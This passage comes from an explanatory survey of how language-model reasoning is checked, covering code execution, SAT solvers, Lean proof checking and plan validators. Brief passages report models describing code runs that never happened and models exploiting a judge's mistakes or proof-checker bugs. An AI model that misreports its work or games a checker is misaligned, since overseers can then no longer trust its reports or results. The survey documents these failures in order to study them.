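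Meaningful variable names improve the model's accuracy, even though the interpreter doesn't need them. Replacing names such as "bagel_cost" with single letters lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.8% to 59.0%, which is worse than chain of thought. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. The names seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

PAL also needs a model that can program. An early OpenAI text model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of the problems with chain of thought and 8.6% with PAL. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 46.9% with chain of thought and 65.8% with PAL.

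Voting removed much of PAL's advantage on GSM8K. With 40 samples per question, chain of thought reached 78.0% and PAL 80.4%. The smaller gap makes sense if many of the arithmetic slips were random.

### What a clean run leaves unchecked

PAL replaces the model's calculation but doesn't check its program. Gao and colleagues describe the answer as guaranteed to be accurate only if the program is correct. Suppose the model reads "$3 each" as $3 in all:

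```
money_initial = 23
bagels = 5
total_price = 3                      # the misreading
answer = money_initial - total_price # 20
```

This program runs without an error message and returns 20 instead of 8. The interpreter would have stopped at a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but here every line is legal and every calculation is right. The mistake is in the formalisation, as with (23 − 20) × 6 in the cafeteria problem. The program never uses the number of bagels, which is a clue but not proof of an error, because word problems sometimes include numbers that the solution doesn't need.

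Adding a test helps only if the test reads the question correctly. A model that believes the bagels cost $3 in all might check that the money left plus the money spent equals the money at the start:

20 + 3 = 23.

The test passes. A test based on the correct reading would compute 20 + 5 × 3 = 35, not 23, and the program would fail. The two tests look equally sensible as code, so you have to reread the question to tell which one is right.

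Suppose 10 out of 100 programs contain a misreading of this kind, and the model repeats the misreading in the tests for 8 of them. If the tests are otherwise correct, 98 programs pass, and 90 of those are correct. Testing therefore raises precision only from 90% to 92%. If the tests shared none of the misreadings, precision would be 100%.

### Using code to check an answer

Code can also check an answer that the model already has. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, read the output and carry on reasoning. Unlike PAL, this version could run code several times and correct itself after an error message or an implausible result.

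Before testing any checks, they varied how much code the model could use on the MATH benchmark. Allowing one block of code, much as in PAL, raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points compared with a prompt that banned code. Letting the model use code freely raised accuracy further, particularly on the harder problems.

*Code-based self-verification* adds one request to the prompt, that the model verify its answer using code. For an equation, the check might put the solution back into the original, a relative of the backward checks that Weng and colleagues carried out in words. The check ends in one of three verdicts:

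- **True:** the model submits the answer.
- **False:** the model revises its solution and checks again, although it sometimes stops here without another check.
- **Uncertain:** the model has found no good way to test the answer and submits it anyway.

Zhou and colleagues then sampled several solutions per problem and used the verdicts to weight a vote. If *n*_T, *n*_U and *n*_F are the numbers of True, Uncertain and False verdicts among the solutions that gave answer *a*, then

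score(*a*) = *w*_T × *n*_T + *w*_U × *n*_U + *w*_F × *n*_F,

where the weights normally satisfy *w*_T > *w*_U > *w*_F. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and that three solutions give the answer 12 with a verdict of False while two give 15 with a verdict of True. A plain vote returns 12. The weighted vote gives 12 a score of 0.6 and 15 a score of 2, so it returns 15.

| GPT-4 with code execution, on MATH | Accuracy (%) |
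|---|---|
| No request to verify | 69.69 |
| Request to verify in words | 69.29 |
| Request to verify with code | 73.54 |
| Verification with code and a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.32 |

The model that Zhou and colleagues used already scored 69.7% without their method. Checking with code added 3.85 points, and voting added another 10.78. The improvement given in the paper's abstract, from 53.9% to 84.3%, is larger because it starts from the score of an earlier GPT-4 system that did not run code. Some of the gain from voting comes from drawing 16 solutions instead of one. The verdicts also contributed, because the weighted vote beat a plain vote at every number of samples tested, and a vote that gave the most weight to solutions judged False did worse than a plain one.

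Checking in words did not help overall and lowered accuracy in four of the seven subjects. Checking with code helped in all seven, but by very different amounts. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory, where a program can often test a candidate directly, but only from 53.4% to 54.0% in geometry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gain in geometry was small because the problems often depend on diagrams.

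Answers with the verdict True were correct 95.88% of the time. This precision is high partly because about 74% of all the answers were correct. By the odds formula given earlier, a True verdict multiplied the odds of a correct answer by roughly 8. If that factor stayed the same on problems where only 5% of candidates are correct, the precision would be about 31%. The factor might well be lower on such problems, because the model that misunderstood the problem also writes the check.

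### What execution still adds

The GSM8K arithmetic that PAL handed to the interpreter soon stopped being difficult for language models. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4 at 92.0% with chain of thought and 92.9% with code execution. Newer studies therefore use harder calculations or problems that require more than calculation.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, repeated Gao's comparison on a larger scale. They tested six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 40 kinds of task, including long arithmetic, searches through networks and hard scheduling-type optimisation problems. Accuracy was 17.21% when the models reasoned in words, 17.37% when they wrote a program and worked out its output in words, and 48.84% when Python ran the program they wrote. Writing the solution as code made no measurable difference unless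 Python ran it.

They also worked out when running the code should win. Let *C* be the event that the program gives the correct answer when run. Let *e* be the probability that the model works out a wrong output even though the program is correct, and *r* the probability that it reaches the correct answer even though the program fails. The advantage of running the code is then

Pr(*C*) × *e* − Pr(not *C*) × *r*.

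The first term was 33.08% and the second 1.61%, a difference of 31.47 percentage points. The second term is small, so models rarely made up for a faulty program by reasoning. The programs were still wrong more than half the time. Most of these tests used models weaker than the current frontier, though Tong and colleagues report that smaller tests on frontier models generally showed the same pattern.

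*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests whether code also helps by giving a model something concrete to reread and revise, using two reasoning models of different sizes. After a model had succeeded at a step by running a program, the researchers left the program and its output in view but allowed no further execution. Accuracy stayed below 0.5%, however often the models revised their work. When the models could run code on a harder version of the task, the larger one often needed only one run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and revising.

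Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why executing programs can extend what a model can do. A hash function scrambles an input into an output that looks random. A program can compute this output, but a model restricted to text has to guess it, and its chance of guessing all *m* bits correctly is 2^(−*m*). In less extreme cases, the program is much shorter than the equivalent reasoning in text. A loop that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas a model working in words would have to write out ten million tests.

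One study compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 512 hard competition problems: one trained to use Python and one limited to text. Each version got 256 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. For 15.4% of the 512 problems, only the Python version found a solution, compared with 1.8% for which only the text version did. These figures measure what the models can reach, and a user would still need a way to find the correct attempt.

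The advantage extended beyond calculation. On the problems least suited to programming, the model with Python was still ahead by about 9 points. Lin and Xu found that the model often used code to explore. In one problem, it derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case and tested it numerically on others before looking for an algebraic proof. Here the program helps identify a claim to try to prove, but the proof still needs its own check.

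The benefit of executing code varies greatly between models. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, chosen because code would help with them but wouldn't be enough to solve them. The table shows five of the models.

| Final answers correct (%) | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 |
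| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| Average of all seven | 37.8 | 43.3 |

How much code helps also depends on the type of problem. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compares four types of mathematical problem and finds the least improvement in geometry, as Zhou and colleagues did. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tasks set in real products, finds that code helped eleven models most with retrieving complete data, filtering it by several conditions and adding it up. Code helped less when the hard part was choosing the right threshold or working out which actions depended on others.

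The advantage can disappear when the difficulty is in reading the question. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 stories about three people and asked for the best way to divide them between two tasks. The model had to infer from the story how good each person was at each task and how well each pair worked together. With PAL, it turned these impressions into numbers and wrote a program to compare the assignments. PAL solved 77.2% of the problems, compared with 68.4% for reasoning in words, but after a single worked example the scores were 87.2% and 88.4%. There are few assignments to compare, so the program added little once the model knew how to read the stories.

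Frontier models also now score about as well in prose as with code on textbook science. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems from 13 textbooks. Models able to write working code scored within about three points of their prose results, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning reached 97.6% with code. Execution still had practical advantages, since prose used about 1.5 times as many tokens over the whole benchmark and exceeded the output limit on three difficult problems.

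Models were also more likely to finish a repetitive calculation when they used code. In one type of problem, the diameter of a particle depends on a correction factor that depends on the diameter. The usual method is to guess a diameter, compute the factor, update the diameter and repeat until the value settles. A program can run this loop to the end, but models working in prose often stopped after one round or just wrote that more rounds were necessary.

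### How models misuse code

A model with an interpreter may search for an answer when the problem needs an argument. Suppose the problem is to decide whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. A program that tests the first 40 values finds a prime every time, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The program tested those 40 values correctly, and the mistake is to assume that the result holds for all the others.

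Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found this kind of substitution in competition mathematics, including in solutions with correct final answers. With code available, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. GPT-5, as judge, chose the solution written without code in 52.4% of comparisons on average, though it chose the solution with code more often for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The margin is small and the judge is a model, so this is weak evidence on its own. The researchers also read the solutions their measures flagged as most suspicious and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them.

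Telling GPT-4.1 to treat program output only as a hint and to derive the solution mathematically lowered the share of correct final answers from 27.0% to 25.1%, although the judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions worked better. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and 27.6% of its final answers were correct.

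Even when a solution contains code, the answer may not come from it. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the final answer appears in the output of at least one code block. For several earlier code-using systems, a large share of the answers failed the test. The model had produced those answers in words, so the successful run of the code was no evidence that they were correct.

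A model's response occasionally describes a code run that never happened. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten such responses. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. The researchers found none from frontier models, but they searched only the wording of the responses. A straightforward remedy is for the system that runs the code to keep its own record of what it ran.

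A program that runs but uses the wrong method is harder to catch. Ran and colleagues built trap problems by changing one condition of a textbook problem so that the usual method no longer applied. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the traps whose original problems it could solve, and the strongest failed 3%. The hardest traps pushed an approximation beyond the range where it is valid, and the models solved 42% of them. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the wrong values that the researchers had predicted the usual method would give.

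One question about air pollution defeated nearly every model. It asks how smoke spreads on a completely overcast night and requires a particular set of coefficients, known as Turner's. Only 2 of 48 runs were correct. GPT-5.5 stated that it was using Turner's coefficients, but its code used a different set, by Briggs, and the rest of its calculation was right. DeepSeek-V4-pro assumed that night air must be stable, although heavy cloud makes it neutral. Qwen-3.5-397B tried to use a formula by Briggs for the width of the plume at distance *x*,

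0.08*x* × (1 + 0.0001*x*)^(−1/2),

but wrote 0.08*x*^0.90 in its place. At *x* = 1,000, the first formula gives about 76 and the second about 40. Python evaluates either without complaint. Having the code does make the errors easier to find, because a reader can compare the formula that ran with the one the question required, but that comparison takes someone who knows what Turner's coefficients are.

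## The case for logical solvers and proof checkers

In the methods of the last section, the model chooses the steps and an interpreter carries them out. With a solver, the model only states what has to be true, and the solver searches for values that fit. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, give a small example. Two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1, and the question asks for the larger number minus 2. To write a Python program, the model would first have to work out that the larger number is (3 + 1) / 2. For a solver, it can write the question down almost as it stands:

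*x* + *y* = 3, *x* − *y* = 1, find *x* − 2.

The solver finds *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, so the answer is 0. Ye and colleagues argue that constraints are closer to the wording of a question than solution steps are, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Follows, contradicted or neither

A set of constraints is *satisfiable* if at least one assignment of values meets all of them, and *unsatisfiable* if none does. The constraints *entail* a claim (the claim follows from them) if the claim is true in every assignment that meets them.

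Suppose a conference has three talks, A, B and C, in three slots. A comes before B, and C is not last. Of the six possible orders, only A-C-B and C-A-B meet both constraints. B is last in both, so "B is last" follows from the constraints. C is last in neither, so "C is last" contradicts them. "A is first" is true in one order and false in the other, so the constraints neither prove nor disprove it.

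Listing the orders works for three talks, but twenty talks have more than two quintillion orders. Solvers instead test whether a claim follows from the constraints by adding the claim's negation and looking for a contradiction. To test "B is last", the solver adds "B is not last". The constraints already rule out C being last, so A would have to be last, but A must come before B. No order satisfies both the original constraints and the negation, so "B is last" follows from the constraints.

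*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) settles each claim with two tests, one with the claim added to the constraints and one with its negation added.

| Claim | With the claim added | With its negation added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is last | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | follows |
| C is last | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | contradicted |
| A is first | satisfiable | satisfiable | neither |

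If both tests come out unsatisfiable, the constraints contradict one another. This can happen if the model mistranslates one of them, for instance by adding "B comes before A". The negation test alone would then be misleading, because no order meets the constraints, with or without the negation, and every claim would seem to follow.

### From the question to the solver and back

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built one of the first systems to connect a language model to solvers. The system works in four stages.

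1. **Formalise.** The model sees a description of a formal language and a few worked examples, then translates the question. For a shelf of five books with the blue book to the right of the yellow one, it gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes blue_book > yellow_book.
2. **Solve.** The system passes the result to a solver that suits the type of problem. One of the four solvers is Prover9, which handles first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some members of a group. Another is Z3, which also handles arithmetic.
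3. **Repair.** If the solver returns an error message, the model reads it and corrects the formula, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. **Translate back.** A result such as "convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3" becomes "the convertible is the oldest".

If the solver couldn't run the formula, the system fell back on chain-of-thought reasoning. Even without the repair stage, it raised GPT-4's accuracy over chain of thought from 70.6% to 78.9% on FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic questions, and from 35.1% to 43.0% on AR-LSAT, which comes from the American law school admission test. On PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated questions that GPT-4 could already answer in words, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 83.2%. (The 18.4% average gain over chain of thought in the paper's abstract is a relative figure for GPT-3.5. In percentage points, the average gain was about 9.)

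The main difficulty was translation. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations of the law school problems ran. Repair raised this to 39.8%, but the share of running translations that gave the correct answer fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. Error messages can help the model fix malformed formulas, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning doesn't produce one. In one case, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the well-formed but incorrect constraint Dan > Eve.

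Ye and colleagues compared solvers with PAL's program-writing approach, using OpenAI's code-davinci-002 for both. They tested the two approaches on GSM8K and on GSM-Sys, a subset of GSM8K containing problems whose human-written solutions use systems of equations.

| Questions answered correctly (%) | GSM8K | GSM-Sys |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 62.7 | 46.5 |
| Model writes a program, interpreter runs it | 72.7 | 43.4 |
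| Model states constraints, then solves them in words | 63.2 | 54.5 |
| Model states constraints, solver solves them | 71.8 | 69.4 |

The solver had no advantage over a program on ordinary word problems. It led by 26 percentage points on systems of equations (the abstract says 23%), because a program can only be right if the model has already rearranged the equations correctly. Ye and colleagues also examined 40 GSM-Sys problems that the solver got right and the model got wrong when working from the same kind of constraints. The model took a wrong approach in 29 of them and only miscalculated in the other 11.

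A solver can also detect when constraints have no solution or more than one, which an interpreter can't. For example, *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x* + 1 have no solution, while *x* = *y* + 1 and *x* > 0 have many. A school problem should have exactly one answer, so either result suggests a faulty translation, and SatLM then gives no answer. On GSM-Sys, SatLM answered 90.0% of the questions and was right on 77.1% of those, while the program-writing method answered 95.8% and was right on 45.2% of those. SatLM still gave wrong answers to 20.6% of all the questions because it solved constraints that did not match the question.

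In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) examined translation errors more closely. They had the model translate each question ten times, ran Prover9 on every translation to get True, False or Uncertain, and took the most common result. With GPT-4, this gave 98.3% accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of artificial rule puzzles, and accuracy stayed near that level however many steps the proof needed. On FOLIO, LINC scored 72.5% and chain of thought 75.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

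The two methods failed in different ways on FOLIO. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the questions whose answer was True or False, compared with 75% for chain of thought. In one example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Harry therefore gained knowledge, but the model's translation omitted the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 returned Uncertain. Translations often lose facts like this one and rarely invent any, so most of their errors turn a definite answer into Uncertain, causing more false rejections than false acceptances.

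### Checking the model's reasoning step by step

These systems give the solver the question and ignore any reasoning the model has written. Newer ones let the model do the reasoning and use a solver to check each step, which makes the third verdict much more important. In the talks puzzle, a model that writes "A is first" has made an unjustified step, although nothing contradicts it. A verifier that looks only for contradictions will pass this step and also the next one, "therefore C is second", which does follow if A is first.

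*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks every step for all three verdicts. In its example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and according to a document, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. The model writes, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." A language model translates this step into logic, but Z3 finds that it does not follow from what is already established, because nothing so far connects age with year of birth. The language model then proposes the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Z3 confirms that this premise is consistent with everything established so far and that the step now follows. If the model can't supply a premise that makes the step follow, VeriCoT marks the step as *ungrounded*.

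Suppose the model had written "at most 15" instead. Feng and colleagues describe this as a contradiction, but with their premise as written, the verdict would be "neither". The premise only limits Charlie's age to 18 or less, and a 14-year-old Charlie would satisfy every constraint. A verifier that checked only for contradictions would have accepted the false step.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet's whole chains of reasoning passed and how often its final answers were correct. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and SARA contains questions about American tax law.

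| % | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Correct answers among those that passed | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Correct answers overall | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

By the odds formula given earlier, passing the check multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 5 on the rule puzzles, but only by 1.7 on tax law and 1.2 on biomedicine. Most correct answers in those two fields failed the check. On SARA, 80.0% of answers were correct, but only 13.2% were both correct and verified. Some of those rejections may be justified, since a correct answer can rest on a bad step.

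VeriCoT depends heavily on the premises that the language model adds. Without them, only 0.6% of the chains on SARA passed. The solver can guarantee that the conclusion follows from the premises, but another language model judges whether the premises are acceptable. Still, someone checking the argument can read a short list of explicit assumptions instead of looking for hidden ones.

*SymDiag* (2026) translates each step into Prolog, a programming language for facts and rules, and tests consistency and entailment. It treats a formula that won't run as a translation error and a step that doesn't follow as a reasoning error, so the system can correct the formula in the first case and the argument in the second.

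*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system that checks only for consistency. It is designed for logic grid puzzles, which involve working out, for example, which pet and house belong to each person. The model makes one claim at a time, and a small program rejects any claim that contradicts those already accepted. An invented claim can therefore pass, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge. On 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with chain of thought, 12 with this check, and all 14 when the program also suggested which open question to try next. In repeated runs, it solved every puzzle with the suggestions alone and 72% with the check alone. The test set is tiny, but the model seems to have mostly needed help choosing its next step and to have made few wrong deductions once it had that help.

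### How a proof checker works

A solver has to find the answer itself, while a *proof checker* receives a finished proof and only confirms that each step follows the rules, which is much easier. In the talks puzzle, a proof that B is last could go like this. The last talk is A, B or C. It isn't C, because a constraint rules that out. It isn't A, because B has to come after A. So it is B. The proof supplies the three cases, so the checker only has to confirm that they cover every possibility and that the constraints exclude two of them.

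In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. A person, a search program or a language model can look for a proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Writing such proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. A few days later, OpenAI published a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Individual mathematicians now use the technique too. *Lean for the working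 mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone who subscribes to a frontier model can verify their own results.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a human-readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

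One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on the Xena blog eight days before the release.

- **Is the formal statement the right one?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
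- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks in detail. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms is essential because anyone who writes Lean code can declare an assumption as a new axiom, even the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it.

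An incident earlier in the year had shown why one checker may not be enough. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel accepted the file because of a bug in how it handled one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the file to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

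Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in discoveries of bugs in proof checkers, because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner had not yet seen a model do so uninstructed. Lean's developers had long recommended running several checkers with different code, since these are unlikely to share a bug, and 36 checkers now take part in a public comparison. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That formal proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

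The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib, follows from Lean's axioms. It doesn't show why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians will need a long time to extract the ideas from the code. Torres reports that a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day as Alpöge's release. Masullo's draft was far easier to read than the machine-written proof but far harder to trust, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

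### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

Unlike self-verification, solvers and proof checkers offer a guarantee that holds however poor the model's judgement is. A false lemma that the model always judges to be true can pass every one of DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated checks. Lean's kernel, however, rejects any proof that doesn't derive the lemma from the axioms.

The benefit is greatest when correct candidates are rare and an imperfect verifier would pass mostly wrong ones. A sound checker accepts no wrong candidates, so every candidate it passes is correct, even if only one in a million is. A lab can therefore let a model attempt an open problem a huge number of times and look only at the attempts that pass. Soundness also matters in training, because models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. The Collatz file shows that a proof checker can have bugs too, but developers can find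 and fix them, then recheck every old proof.

Solvers and proof checkers check the formal statement, which may be a faulty translation of the original. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language kept the original meaning.

Much everyday reasoning has no obvious formal version. Pan and colleagues concede that first-order logic can't easily express every problem, and Olausson and colleagues expect more trouble with long passages, which leave a lot for the reader to infer. Ordinary rules also tend to have unstated exceptions. People accept both that birds fly and that penguins are birds that don't, but translating the first claim literally as "all birds fly" and adding the facts about a single penguin makes the constraints unsatisfiable. Other logics can handle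 exceptions, but they need other solvers, and the model has to choose correctly when to use them.

Solvers can also run out of time. Ye and colleagues note that formulas with "for all" and "there exists", or with products of unknowns, can take a great deal of computation to solve. In first-order logic, no program can settle every question in finite time. Any practical system therefore needs a time limit and has to keep "no verdict yet" separate from the verdict "neither". Otherwise, it will report that a step doesn't follow when the solver only ran out of time.

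Proof checkers avoid the search but still need computing power. Buzzard writes on Xena that his own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could confirm that it compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

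## How checking a plan differs from checking an answer

Once a proof checker has accepted a lemma, it stays true for the rest of the proof, but any action in a plan can change which facts are true. The coat's owner, for instance, no longer has the cash after paying the cleaner. A verifier therefore has to work through all the earlier steps before it can check a later one.

### The formal test

Most programs that check plans build on STRIPS, a formalism named after an early planning program. It describes the world at one moment as a *state*, which is a list of true facts, and treats any fact not on the list as false. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and a *goal* is a list of facts that must be true when the plan ends.

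Suppose a plan begins in the state *s*₀ and consists of the actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*_T. The validator does two things for each action *a*_t in turn.

1. It checks that every precondition holds in the current state: pre(*a*_t) ⊆ *s*_(t−1). If one doesn't, the plan fails here.
2. It works out the next state by removing what the action deletes and adding what it adds: *s*_t = (*s*_(t−1) \ del(*a*_t)) ∪ add(*a*_t).

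After the last action, it checks that every fact in the goal *G* is true: *G* ⊆ *s*_T.

The usual way to write such tasks down for a computer is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain that it uses two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and the available actions, and the task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Together they make up the *domain model*. This is how the action of picking up a block looks in PDDL:

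```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A block is "clear" if nothing stands on it. The effects marked "not" are the facts that the action deletes.

VAL, a widely used plan validator, reads the two files and a proposed plan, runs the test above, and reports whether the plan is valid. It is a sound verifier, and Stechly and colleagues used it as the outside check on GPT-4's plans for stacking blocks.

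### Swapping two blocks

Suppose block A stands on block B, B stands on the table, and the goal is to put B on A. A robot hand can hold one block at a time. The following four-step plan passes.

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A on B, B on table, A clear, hand empty |
| 1. Lift A off B | A on B, A clear, hand empty | holding A, B on table, B clear |
| 2. Put A on the table | holding A | A and B on table, both clear, hand empty |
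| 3. Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | holding B, A on table, A clear |
| 4. Put B on A | holding B, A clear | B on A, A on table, B clear, hand empty |

A model might instead propose "Pick up B, put it on A". This plan fails at step 1, because picking up B requires B to be clear and A is on top of it. A reader who looks only at the last step may well accept the plan, because that step gives the right end state.

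A program that tracks every effect still has to check preconditions. If it applied the effects of these two actions without checking their preconditions, it would end with "B on A" in its list of facts and report success. The list would also still contain "A on B", because neither action deletes it, so according to the list each block would be on top of the other.

### Simulation in place of an answer key

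The four-step plan is one of infinitely many valid plans, because after putting A down, the robot could pick it up and put it down again any number of times before moving B. No answer key could list them all, but a validator can check any plan without one by simulating it.

Some planning benchmarks do use an answer key. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, scored by exact match. In one problem, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing her exam admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel 25 minutes to the exam centre, whose gate closes at 8:45. She can start printing at any time from 8:00 to 8:10, and a simulation would accept all of these plans. Masud and colleagues add objectives and tie-breaking rules, such as the earliest completion time, where a problem needs them to have a single correct answer. If the objective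 is the earliest arrival, a plan that starts at 8:05 scores zero even though it gets her to the exam on time.

A validator can also locate an error. VAL reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions, whereas a wrong final number doesn't show which line of a calculation went wrong. VAL can't check the later steps, because the formal test defines no next state after an impossible action. A plan may therefore contain more errors that VAL can find only after someone repairs the first.

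*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) used these reports to find out how plans go wrong. The study described 50 tasks in ordinary language, including stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds, and kept a PDDL version hidden for checking. It tested four older models from OpenAI and Google that were not built to reason at length. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible when its turn came, while 2.5% to 9% could be carried out in full but missed the goal. Plans with an impossible action made up 89% of the failures.

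In a second experiment, the models took one action at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt, as it might with a real machine. The best success rate was 40.0%, compared with 77.5% when the models wrote out a whole plan. The models could ask for the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The step-by-step setting can't explain the drop, because a model could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out one action at a time.

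### Rules that bind every step

Some rules apply throughout a plan, so a verifier that checks only the end state will miss violations. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-debated study from Apple, to test models that reason at length before answering.

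Suppose there are two pairs, the boat holds two people, and a model proposes five crossings:

1. Agent 1 and agent 2 cross.
2. Agent 1 returns.
3. Agent 1 and actor 1 cross.
4. Agent 2 returns.
5. Agent 2 and actor 2 cross.

The plan never overloads the boat, and it gets everyone to the far bank. But after the second crossing, actor 2 is on the near bank with agent 1 while agent 2 is on the far bank. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a single unsafe state invalidates the whole plan. This strictness is reasonable because an equally short plan avoids the unsafe state by sending pair 2 across first.

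Shojaee and colleagues wrote a simulator that checks every crossing against these rules. Checking each move revealed a difference between puzzles that final scores would not show. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100 when there were ten discs. In river crossing, it made its first mistake after about four moves.

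### Three verdicts

A validator's result is more informative than a yes or no. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes in *SafeInferCom*, a system for planning robot tasks.

| Verdict | Example with the two blocks |
|---|---|
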